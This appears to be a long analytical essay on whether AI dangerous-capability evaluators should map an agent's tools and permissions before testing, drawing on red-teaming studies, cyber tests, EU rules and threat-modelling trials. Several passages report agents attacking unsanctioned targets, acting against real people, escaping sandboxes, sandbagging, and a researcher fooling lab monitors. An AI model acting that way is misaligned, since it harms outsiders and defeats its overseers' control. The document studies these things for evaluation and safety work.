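1. What an agent can do depends on its affordances.
2. A test shows only what happens on the routes it exercises.
3. Evaluators who have not mapped the system choose those routes by habit.
4. A map made beforehand widens the choice at an acceptable cost.

If all four premises are true, evaluators who start with a map should find more dangerous capabilities for the same effort. The first two need only some careful wording. Most of the disagreement is about the other two, which are claims about how testers behave and what maps contain. The four premises support the revisable version of the proposal better than the strict one, because they are compatible with running a few tests before drawing the map.

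### What an agent can do, and what a test shows

An evaluator of dangerous capabilities may object to the first premise on the grounds that affordances are temporary. A customer can connect a new tool in an afternoon, so it might be better to ignore the agent's current affordances and test what the model could do whatever affordances it had.

Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as independent, and recommend closer auditing as either increases. On this view, a very capable model with few tools and a modest one with full control of a supercomputing cluster both deserve scrutiny. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that several moderate abilities may be enough for effective action when a workflow combines them, and that a dangerous-capability result matters only if the tested abilities transfer to the tools and permissions on the path to harm. The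 first premise is therefore true of contextual and reachable capabilities but not of absolute ones.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, supports the second premise. It argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is really about a testing configuration unless it comes with an account of elicitation, the testers' effort to draw those capabilities out. It also reports a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that elicitation made much more difference on certain agentic tasks than switching model versions.

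Taken literally, though, the premise would make testing pointless, because evaluators could not use any result to predict the next case. Engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking every piece of it, and *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI evaluation. The paper treats a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a wine glass, and writes it as *p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*), the probability of a behaviour *v* given the features of the context *π* and the properties of the system *θ*. The evaluator holds the system fixed, varies the context and records how the probability changes. If the resulting curve is good enough, the evaluator can use it to estimate what would happen in cases that are too dangerous to test.

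That procedure begins with a hypothesis about which features of the context matter, and Voudouris and colleagues admit that AI has no mature theory to supply one. They suggest the availability of tools as one such feature. A map is an easy source of these hypotheses. An evaluator who knows that software blocks one route and only a line in the prompt blocks another has a reason to test both. The second premise is therefore too strong. A test can provide evidence about a route it does not exercise, but only if the evaluator has grounds for thinking that route is like the one tested.

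Mapping may help an evaluator tell routes apart, but a model can still deliberately do badly on every one of them. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), an evaluator can certify only the distinctions it can draw. A model that knows which inputs the evaluator cannot tell apart can answer them as a weaker model would.

### Choosing routes by habit

The best evidence for the third premise is indirect. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. In red-teaming, people or programs attack an AI system to find harmful behaviour. Some instructions contained little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories.

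Feffer and colleagues then rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. Using these versions, the same automated attacker made 22,500 attacks on five models. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. They conclude that an exercise's coverage depends largely on how it is designed. If testers find few harms of some kind, that is evidence about their instructions as well as about the model.

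The attacker in this experiment was a model writing prompts to other models, so we can't infer from the results how people choose routes through an agent with tools. But the results make it plausible that choices made before a test have a large effect on its outcome.

But a tester's habits may reflect experience. Someone who has attacked fifty systems might try email first because most of them failed there. That experience should carry over to the parts that agents have in common, but it is less likely to help with combinations specific to one agent, such as leaking a customer record through a calendar invitation. Whether the gain from a map outweighs the value of experience depends on how good the experience is, so it helps to put some numbers on the comparison.

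### A simple model of what a map is worth

Suppose one of the office agent's 15 routes leads to a serious failure, and each route is equally likely to be that one. The chance of finding the failure is *c* × *d*, where *c* is the chance that somebody tests its route and *d* is the chance that testing that route reveals the failure. All the figures here are invented.

A team without a map tests five of the 15 routes, so *c* = 5/15 = 0.33. If *d* = 0.6, the team finds the failure with probability 0.33 × 0.6 = 0.20. Repeating the same tests could raise *d* to at most 1, so the probability can't exceed 0.33, because two times out of three the failure is on a route the team doesn't test.

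A team with a map spreads its effort over 12 of the 15 routes, so *c* = 12/15 = 0.8. Each route gets less attention, so *d* falls to 0.4. The chance of finding the failure is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

This assumes that the dangerous route is on the map. If it is there only with probability *r*, and the team never tests anything off the map, the chance becomes 0.32*r*. Mapping first is then better only if 0.32*r* > 0.20, or *r* > 0.625, so a map that misses four in ten dangerous routes would be worse than no map. The nearest thing to an estimate of *r* comes from trials of threat modelling that measure recall.

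The break-even value moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Chance without a map | Chance with a complete map | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Experienced testers pick the right route half the time | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Every test is an independent attempt, and both teams run the same number | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| The same, but mapping takes a quarter of the budget | 0.20 | 0.20 | About 1 |
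| A few tests on a route reveal as much as many | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| The mapping team has a 10% chance of finding a failure that is off the map | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Experience matters most, because if the team without a map includes the dangerous route among its five 53% of the time instead of 33%, even a complete map gives no advantage.

The benefit of mapping depends on how quickly *d* falls as testers spread the same number of tests over more routes. If the tests are independent, going from five routes to 12 reduces *d* from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4^(5/12) = 0.32, which is lower than the 0.4 in the example. The example's figure makes sense only if later tests on a route partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. But a script can often establish in one attempt whether the harness blocks a text message, and then *d* stays at 0.6 however many routes are tested. Mapping is therefore more useful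 for checking permissions than for testing behaviour that varies from run to run.

The obvious objection to the fourth premise is that mapping can use too much of the budget, and the row in which it takes a quarter shows that this objection can be decisive. NIST's skilled assessor could spend many hours on one system's documentation and might use up that quarter before running a single test. But the map need not be so thorough. Listing the office agent's sources, stores and actions takes far less time than a full STRIDE analysis, and testers can reuse the list until someone changes the tools.

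The model understates the advantage of mapping first in one respect. It reduces the mapping team's chances when the map is incomplete but leaves the other team's at one in three, which assumes that those testers can find routes missing from the map. They might if they explore the running system. But a tester who had read that the office agent's web reader only fetches pages would have missed its web forms too. If both teams overlook the same routes, *r* reduces both chances equally, and mapping first gives the better chance however incomplete the map is.

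The model overstates the value of a map in another way, because the whole gain comes from testing more routes, which a team without a map could also do. Mapping is worth the effort only if testers would otherwise have missed or skipped the other seven routes.

### The rival: give the model every useful tool

Evaluators could instead try to measure the most that the model can do. If it fails with every useful tool, it should also fail with fewer, so they wouldn't need to map the deployment.

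*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes the most demanding way of doing this, as part of setting out how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks. Evaluators give the model tools such as a web browser, build a harness for it and fine-tune it (train it further on specific data). They repeat this over several rounds, ideally until they know of nothing else that would predictably improve its performance much.

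*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for looking at an agent's best performance instead of its average. Human helpers may step in when a CAPTCHA or a broken server stops the agent for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. The aim is early warning, since what an agent can do only in favourable conditions today may soon be common. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, ties the amount of effort to what a motivated bad actor would put in, but concedes there is no clear place to stop.

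This approach works well for showing that an absolute capability exists. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a recent test by the institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in, and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test showed that the model can break into a hardened network without human help, and it didn't require mapping a customer's deployment.

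Failures are harder to interpret. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but the institute notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) or different prompts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a case in which earlier testing had underestimated a model. With a new harness from a project called Naptime, the model exploited 71% of a set of software vulnerabilities on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used a single simple harness, describes its results as a conservative lower bound. "Upper-limit testing" therefore aims to find a model's maximum capability but establishes only a lower bound on it.

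A minimum can still be reassuring if it is far below the level of danger. *Safety Cases* (2024) accepts such arguments when developers can show a large margin of safety, and gives GPT-2 as an example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It predicts that the approach will scale poorly, because more capable systems will have some of the dangerous capabilities. This has now happened in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level of capability, and the Zero Energy results support that rating.

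At that point the developer needs a different argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it, from the claim that it can but restrictions prevent it from doing so. To check the second claim, an evaluator has to know what the restrictions are and what enforces them, and a map should record both.

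Upper-limit testing also leaves out routes specific to a deployment. The office manager cannot learn from Zero Energy whether customer records can leave through a web form. A weak model might leak them as easily as a strong one, since it only has to follow a bad instruction.

Propensity also needs separate tests. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cyber evaluations that tested whether models would attack out-of-bounds targets. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that adding propensities to capabilities improved predictions of AI systems' performance. A map cannot measure propensity either, but it lists the opportunities that a propensity test should offer.

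Finally, evaluators may not know what access they have given. On Zero Energy, a setup error let the models start with more access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no login credentials, but in effect they started as an attacker with a foothold. The institute now plans to test outside and inside starting points separately. OpenAI describes another case in which a testing company meant to isolate its evaluations from the internet, but a misconfiguration let the models connect.

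Deliberately giving agents broad access can also go wrong. The AI Security Institute gave agents open internet access in a cyber challenge because it wanted them to have the tools an attacker would have. Its *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls on internet access, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers measuring the upper limit of an agent's capabilities don't need a map of the deployment, but they do need a map of their own test environment, and this need grows as they provide more tools.

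### A model with no single deployment

A developer about to release a general-purpose model does not know whether a bank, a hospital or a criminal will connect it to something next month, and cannot map deployments that don't exist yet. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that before release, the developer can only assess the model itself.

To get around part of this problem, Sharkey and colleagues recommend that developers release a system in stages, perhaps to trusted evaluators first and the public last, with an audit before each stage. They also recommend auditing any decision to expand a system's affordances. The developer could then measure the upper limit of the model's capabilities before release, and whoever connects the model to tools could map the resulting agent. Developers that sell their own agents could map those too.

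This reply narrows the claim, since mapping would come first in evaluating each agent but not in evaluating the model. Mapping also does little for models with downloadable weights, because users can attach any tool without telling anyone. Sharkey and colleagues would require an audit to show that the risks are sufficiently small before a developer released such a model, and that audit would have to rely mainly on absolute capabilities.

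### Tools that the agent makes for itself

A list of tools made before testing is also less useful if the agent can build new ones, because the list won't include them. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools on Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

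The models also got into a network even though its designers had used threat modelling and experts had reviewed its security design. This is some evidence against relying on maps, but it is an imperfect test because the designers were trying to defend the network, not predict what a particular agent would do. The setup error may also have opened routes that the design had closed.

The best reply is to map the boundary around the agent, as for any agent that runs code, since a network scanner the agent writes itself still has to work within that boundary. But the boundary may have an unknown flaw, like the one through which OpenAI's models left their sandbox in July 2026. *r* therefore depends on the model as well as the map. A map that shows nine-tenths of the routes a weak model can use may show only half of those a stronger model can use, so *r* may now be below the break-even value for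 a map that was good enough last year.

### Whether a map narrows the testers' attention

Testers who receive a list of 15 routes may test those 15 and stop. A map can turn an open-ended search into a checklist, so routes missing from the map get less attention than they would have without one.

Feffer and colleagues' experiment gives some support to this worry. For harm to people's autonomy, 19.2% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named only the broad category, compared with 15.3% when they named one specific harm. Against one small model, the rate fell from 23.8% to 9.7%. The researchers attribute this to the narrower target, which left the attacker less room to search productively. The rate also fell for physical harm, from 14.6% to 12.5%, but rose for psychological harm, from 20.7% to 22.7%.

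Focus therefore lowered the attack success rate in two areas and raised it in one. The experiment did not measure how varied the attacks were, and on the most heavily guarded model the named physical harms triggered refusals, which have nothing to do with the attacker's attention. The results are a reason to take the objection seriously, but they don't show how much a map would narrow a tester's search of an agent.

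The material testers receive may also affect how well their attacks work. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. The examples and definitions were part of the original instructions, so something else about those instructions could explain the differences. If the same pattern holds here, one route worked out in full would help testers more than a table of threat categories, though they might also be tempted to copy that route.

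Evaluators can reduce the danger by trying to find errors in the map. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out five phases for red-teaming agents, one of which compares what the agent can do with what its makers have declared. In that phase, testers look for undeclared tools, settings outside the stated range and unexpected combinations. In the simple model, even a 10% chance of finding a failure outside the map lowers the break-even *r* from 0.63 to 0.45, if the search takes little time away from the other tests.

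A team could also withhold the map from one tester during the first round, then compare results. If that tester keeps finding failures on routes the others never tried, the map is leading the others to miss failures, in addition to taking hours to draw.

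## Documents on current practice: what evaluators record before they test

How much the proposal would change current practice depends on how much mapping evaluators already do. Rules and published reports only partly show this. They are better evidence of what evaluators must record than of what evaluators know, because companies keep much of that knowledge private.

### Banks: intelligence before the attack

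Some European banks already undergo tests that begin with a formal information-gathering phase. Under the European Central Bank's (ECB) TIBER-EU framework, hired attackers try to break into a bank's live systems. The framework's first version dates from 2018 and its latest update from January 2025 (ECB, 2025). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act provides for such tests on financial firms, which can follow TIBER-EU to comply.

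The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires a bank to start with a scope document that lists its critical functions, the computer systems behind each one, the outside suppliers of those systems, and the "flags" (the objectives the attackers will try to reach). The public authority overseeing the test must validate this document.

An intelligence firm then spends four to six weeks researching who might attack the bank and what they could use, such as leaked passwords, vulnerable software, lookalike web domains and revealing posts by employees. The bank also gives the firm a technical overview of each system in scope, because outsiders can rarely learn much about internal systems lawfully. The firm proposes attack scenarios, and the bank picks at least three. Once the authority's test manager has approved the firm's report, the testers take two or three weeks to turn it into a test plan,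 which also needs approval. They then attack for at least 12 weeks.

This is closest to the version of mapping first in which the map can be revised. The attackers usually begin with more reconnaissance, the bank can change the flags after reading the intelligence report, and the testers can replace one scenario during the attack. The intelligence firm must come from outside the bank, even when the attackers are the bank's own staff, so the people who draw the map and the people who use it are less likely to overlook the same things.

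If the attack lasts the minimum 12 weeks, the intelligence work takes up 20 to 30 percent of the testing phase. In the simple model above, mapping gave no advantage once it took a quarter of the budget, if every test was an independent attempt. The comparison is loose because weeks are a poor measure of cost, but the ECB evidently considers substantial preparation worthwhile. One reason, which doesn't apply to many AI evaluators, is that a careless test could crash a bank's live systems or expose its data.

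TIBER-EU is a rulebook, and nobody has used it to compare banks attacked with and without the intelligence phase. AI laboratories would also find its timetable hard to copy. A bank normally goes through a test every three years, whereas OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 less than 11 weeks apart. A laboratory could not fit even the shortest attack TIBER-EU allows between those two releases, but it could keep a map of its test environment and update it for each model.

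### What the EU code asks of model providers

For AI, the nearest European counterpart is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

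The chapter covers providers of the most advanced models but not AI systems built from them, so the company with the office agent has no duties under it. The model's provider must still consider, as far as it can reasonably foresee them, the architecture of such systems and the other software customers may connect.

A provider that follows the chapter first identifies the risks, then analyses them, then decides whether they are acceptable. During identification, it lists the risks and examines their sources, which include affordances such as access to tools, other AI systems, computing power and critical infrastructure. The same list of sources includes the level of human oversight. The provider then writes scenarios for each risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this approach to identification as an advance on current practice. Model evaluations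 belong to the analysis stage, so in principle a provider considers tools before it runs its main tests.

The steps of the analysis follow a much looser order than in TIBER-EU, and they may overlap and repeat. The provider also runs lighter evaluations throughout the model's life, and a change in affordances can trigger one. This is a sensible rule for anyone who connects new tools to an agent. No outsider has to approve the list of risks before testing starts.

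| | TIBER-EU | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What comes before the main tests | A list of critical functions and systems, then a report on how attackers could reach them | A list of risks and their sources, then scenarios |
| Who writes it | The bank and an outside intelligence firm | The model's provider |
| Outside approval before testing | Required | Not required |
| What the testers test | A particular bank's live systems | A model, in conditions that match its expected use |

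The code also requires less detail. A provider could probably meet the requirement on affordances by noting that customers will connect its model to email, without recording which account an agent uses, what that account can open, or whether it is software or a line in the prompt that blocks a message.

The rules on elicitation come closer to requiring a map. Evaluators must at least match the abilities of the relevant malicious users and the context in which people are expected to use the model, for example by giving it an equivalent harness or tools. They are supposed to base this on integrations planned for the model, or that they know customers already use with similar models, so someone has to find out what those integrations are. A provider that sells its own coding agent can do this thoroughly for that agent, but it is unlikely to learn that one customer's web reader also submits forms.

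The code's glossary suggests that one way a provider can show that a result holds outside the test is to document the test environment and how it differs from the real world. This amounts to comparing a map of the test with a map of the deployment.

Before putting a model on the market, the provider sends the EU's AI Office a report containing the following:

- a high-level description of the model's affordances, together with its system prompt
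- the provider's assumptions about how others would integrate the model
- how it conducted each relevant evaluation and drew out the model's capabilities
- the access and resources that internal and external testers had
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation

A sample may be an agent's whole trajectory, from which the AI Office could see which tools the agent used. It could easily miss tools that were available but never called, and a separate inventory is most useful for these.

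The code gives a good reason to keep records early, though in the context of serious incidents rather than evaluations. Information about what led to an incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time the provider hears of it. Details of a test configuration can be lost in the same way. If an engineer corrects a network setting after a strange result, a map drawn the following week will show the corrected network rather than the one that produced the result.

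### What the laboratories publish

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's tests and safeguards. Some laboratories also publish risk reports covering several models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) give an idea of how the two laboratories divide up the subject. The table matches the contents of a map with the sections that cover them most directly.

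| Part of a map | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI, GPT-6.2, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes to harm | Specific pathways, with a risk assessment for each | | Threat modelling, including biological and chemical threats |
| Isolation of test agents | Sandboxing in training and evaluations | | |
| Restrictions and what enforces them | Blocking classifiers and reviews of code changes | Whether the model respects restrictions, warnings and automatic review | Safeguards |
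| Tools | | Behaviour with a broken search tool | |
| Contact with other agents | | Unintended communication between agents | |
| Use in deployment | Monitoring and sandboxing of internal use | Internal deployment, and a simulation of internal coding traffic | Internal deployment |

An empty cell means that no section heading closely matches that item. The information may well be in the account of a particular evaluation, as facts about tools, credentials, memory and harnesses often are. Both companies organise these documents by risk and behaviour, so a reader who wanted to know everything one test agent could reach would have to piece it together from separate evaluations.

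The headings show some attention to the model's surroundings. Anthropic treats sandboxing in evaluations separately from sandboxing in internal deployments, so it recognises that the two can differ. It also argues separately that its threat modelling is adequate, so a reviewer can dispute that claim. OpenAI used simulated traffic from Codex, its coding agent, to forecast misaligned behaviour, which should bring the test closer to the agent's normal work.

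None of this establishes whether threat modelling came before testing, because people often write up work in a different order from the one in which they did it. Anthropic puts its threat model near the beginning of its argument about misalignment, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card puts threat modelling under safeguards, after the capability results.

One sentence about access can make a result much easier to interpret. In its abstract for the Zero Energy tests, the AI Security Institute warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their cyber safeguards on, as they are in public deployment. Without that warning, a reader might assume any customer could get the same behaviour from the product.

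An agent's stated access can also be wrong. In the incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. If Anthropic had filled in a table of tools and network access from the instructions for those evaluations, the table would have wrongly recorded that Claude had no internet access.

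### What outside reviewers were allowed to know

Outside evaluators often have access to information that the public does not. In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which examined whether AI agents used inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to specific non-public information, including how they used these models internally.

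To find out what the agents could do, METR combined this information with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. One challenge was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR also collected incidents in which agents had overstepped their instructions or hidden what they did, including some that the companies had reported privately. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

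The second part of that conclusion depends on the companies' defences as much as on the models, and a capability benchmark can't measure those defences. METR's reasoning about them resembles tracing routes on a map. Because of its architecture, each company's most capable model can't carry out long chains of serial reasoning without writing them down. The models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a plan for difficult sabotage would probably appear in text that a monitor could read.

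To test whether monitors would catch a misbehaving model, a METR researcher spent weeks playing the part of one inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore expects current models to find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

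The estimate of risk therefore depends on one information flow, which is whether the monitor receives the text in which an agent plans. Someone who could only talk to the model would have had no reliable way to find out whether it does. Among these documents, this is the best example of knowledge about a system changing the meaning of a capability result.

METR still relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look legible, and on what they told it about their monitoring. Its account presents company information and test results side by side, and does not describe a mapping phase that had to finish before the tests began. METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. That supports using both kinds of evidence, as in the any-order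 version, but does not show whether collecting the system information first would have led to better tests.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) drew on much less information. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators. The reviewers could judge Anthropic's argument and the evidence Anthropic included in the report, but this arrangement did not let them independently examine the systems it described.

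Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. They thought the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its own document led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

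Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had far greater access. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

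METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore cannot check most of the basis for the assessment's conclusions. The assessment concerns the pace of AI research, so the missing material was not necessarily about tools or permissions. Still, the public record should not be treated as a complete account of what evaluators knew, because an evaluator may have a detailed map and publish none of it.

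Evaluators have good reason to keep such a map private, since a list of an agent's credentials and weak points would help an attacker. METR reached a useful compromise for its own evidence by publishing a table of the important items it could and could not discuss. Evaluators could similarly state that a map exists, when they made it, which parts someone checked against the running system, and which of their conclusions depend on it, without revealing the routes.

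### A map of a threat

In June 2026, Apollo Research published a different sort of map, a threat map on losing control of systems that automate AI research and development. It has a compact and a detailed view, and draws on existing threat scenarios and Apollo's own expertise. It covers only pathways in which the AI system itself carries out the harmful actions.

Apollo's earlier framework, with its questions about deployment, affordances and permissions, starts from a particular system and its surroundings. The threat map starts from a bad outcome and applies to any system that meets three conditions:

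- A company has deployed it for AI research and development.
- It is capable enough to take certain detailed actions, though not necessarily perfectly or without detection.
- It is misaligned and has a propensity to scheme, meaning that it would covertly pursue goals its developer does not share.

An evaluator would want to test the second and third conditions. Apollo assumes them to work out what might follow, which is a reasonable way to choose tests but provides no evidence that any existing system meets the conditions. The threat map also can't show which pathways are open at a given laboratory. If one pathway requires an agent to alter the data used to train its successor, for example, the evaluator would need a map of that laboratory's agent to learn whether the agent's account can write to the data.

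The two kinds of map therefore complement each other when evaluators map before testing. An evaluator with only the system map may see a writable folder and miss its significance, while one with only the threat map may spend weeks testing a form of sabotage that the agent lacks the access to carry out. Apollo invites people to suggest missing mechanisms and mitigations, so it evidently expects the threat map to change.

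### Benchmarks with different agents inside

Differences in access confuse comparisons most on public benchmarks, because people rank models by the scores. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks published since 2023 and classified how each one works along six dimensions, including the realism of the environment and what they call the "agent capability envelope". The benchmarks are concentrated in sandboxed, constrained settings, and often measure safety without measuring whether the agent can do useful work.

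An answer that would be harmless as text can cause harm when an agent has tools to act on it. Li and colleagues point out that refusing to write malware offers little protection if an agent will run a command that downloads and executes it. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, the older model GPT-4o completed 48–55% of the tasks when it had tools, even without a jailbreak. In InjecAgent, which tests for prompt injection, GPT-4 was vulnerable in 24–47% of cases with one harness.

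Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks agreed on which models are safer. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and got 0.10 (*p* = 0.94). Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance.

Tool access can't be assumed to explain all of this, because the four benchmarks covered three kinds of risk: harmful requests, prompt injection and the pursuit of goals in ways that break constraints. A model that resists one well may resist another badly. Isolating the effect of access would require keeping the model and the task fixed and changing only the tools. Li and colleagues also exclude benchmarks that measure only capability, so their findings apply more to how safely agents behave than to the most dangerous thing they can do.

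The survey by Li and colleagues does give evaluators a reason to record more than tools. When an agent's working memory fills up, the harness may summarise the earlier text and drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". An agent could therefore keep that instruction in a short test but lose it in a long deployment, even with the same model, tools and permissions. Li and colleagues also cite research in which refusal rates shifted by 30–70% once the text exceeded 100,000 tokens.

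## Trials with human analysts: what threat modelling finds and misses

Researchers have measured how well people list the threats to conventional software, mostly with students as the analysts and STRIDE as the method. These trials are the closest evidence on how many of an agent's dangerous routes a mapping team would notice. But the analysts worked from documents, looked only for security flaws and did not attack the software, so the results apply only partly to dangerous capabilities.

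### How much a STRIDE team overlooks

Scandariato and colleagues ran their trial with 57 students over three years of a master's course at KU Leuven in Belgium. Teams of three to five analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. Each team had about 50 pages of documentation, a four-hour supervised session and around ten days to finish at home. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a version with no security controls. In the third year, four teams analysed a version to which they had added controls on who could log in and what each user could do.

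To measure recall, the researchers needed a list of the threats to the publishing system. Two of them went through the threat trees in the standard book on STRIDE and decided which templates applied. A team got credit for a template if its report contained a valid example.

On average, a team in the first two years found 21 valid threats, overlooked 39 and reported five that were wrong. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. The teams found 1.8 valid threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. One team found 53 of its 55 threats, which raised the average recall above what most teams achieved. The median team found about a quarter of its threats.

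In the third year, precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31. The diagrams averaged 47 elements instead of 14, the work took 74 person-hours instead of 25, and the teams found only 0.5 valid threats per hour.

Scandariato and colleagues conclude that STRIDE is easy to learn but fairly slow and leaves many threats undetected. The students in their study didn't seem to realise how many threats they had missed. Teams that spent longer did not find more. Teams that rated the search as harder did find more, perhaps because they had a better idea of what the task involved.

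Recall in this trial measures the share of threats that analysts listed, which is narrower than the completeness of their map. A recall of 0.36 therefore doesn't show that the maps fell below 0.63, the completeness at which mapping first breaks even in the simple model. All ten teams in the first two years drew correct diagrams, and the threats they missed could have been worked out from those diagrams. A tester with a correct diagram can still try a route that the analysts failed to list, so evaluators should give testers the map as well as the list of threats.

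The true recall may also be lower than 0.36, because the reference list came from a catalogue. Suppose the publishing system had 20 more threats that no template covered, and the average team found none of them. The team would then have found 21 of 80 threats instead of 21 of 60, a recall of 0.26. This problem is worse for AI agents, because people have had much less time to learn how they fail. The catalogue in this trial predates language-model agents and has no branch for prompt injection.

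### Parts or connections

In a second variant of STRIDE, the analyst goes through the interactions between parts, such as a sensor sending readings to a gateway, instead of the parts themselves. This might suit agents better, since their dangerous routes often run through several parts that are harmless alone.

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) tested both variants on 110 master's students in 27 teams, who had four hours to analyse a home monitoring system. Teams that went part by part had a recall of 0.62, against 0.49 for teams that went through interactions. This was the only significant overall difference. The interaction variant may have had lower recall because its instructions are more complicated. The full results are in Tuma's *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (2021).

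Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison with 45 students in 22 teams, nearly all pairs, who had about two hours. They also found no significant difference in productivity or precision, although this time the small differences favoured the interaction-based variant. Nor could they show that the variants were equivalent to within half a threat per hour and five percentage points of precision, which is unsurprising with so few teams and precision ranging from 0 to 0.87. They did not count overlooked threats, so they did not retest the original study's one significant overall difference.

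| Trial | Teams | Valid threats per hour | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, no controls | 10 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, some controls | 4 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, parts | 14 | 4.35 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, interactions | 13 | 3.27 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, parts | 12 | 2.5 | 0.40 | Not measured |
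| Mbaka and Tuma, interactions | 10 | 3.57 | 0.43 | Not measured |

The trials used different systems and counted hours differently, so comparisons between them are unreliable.

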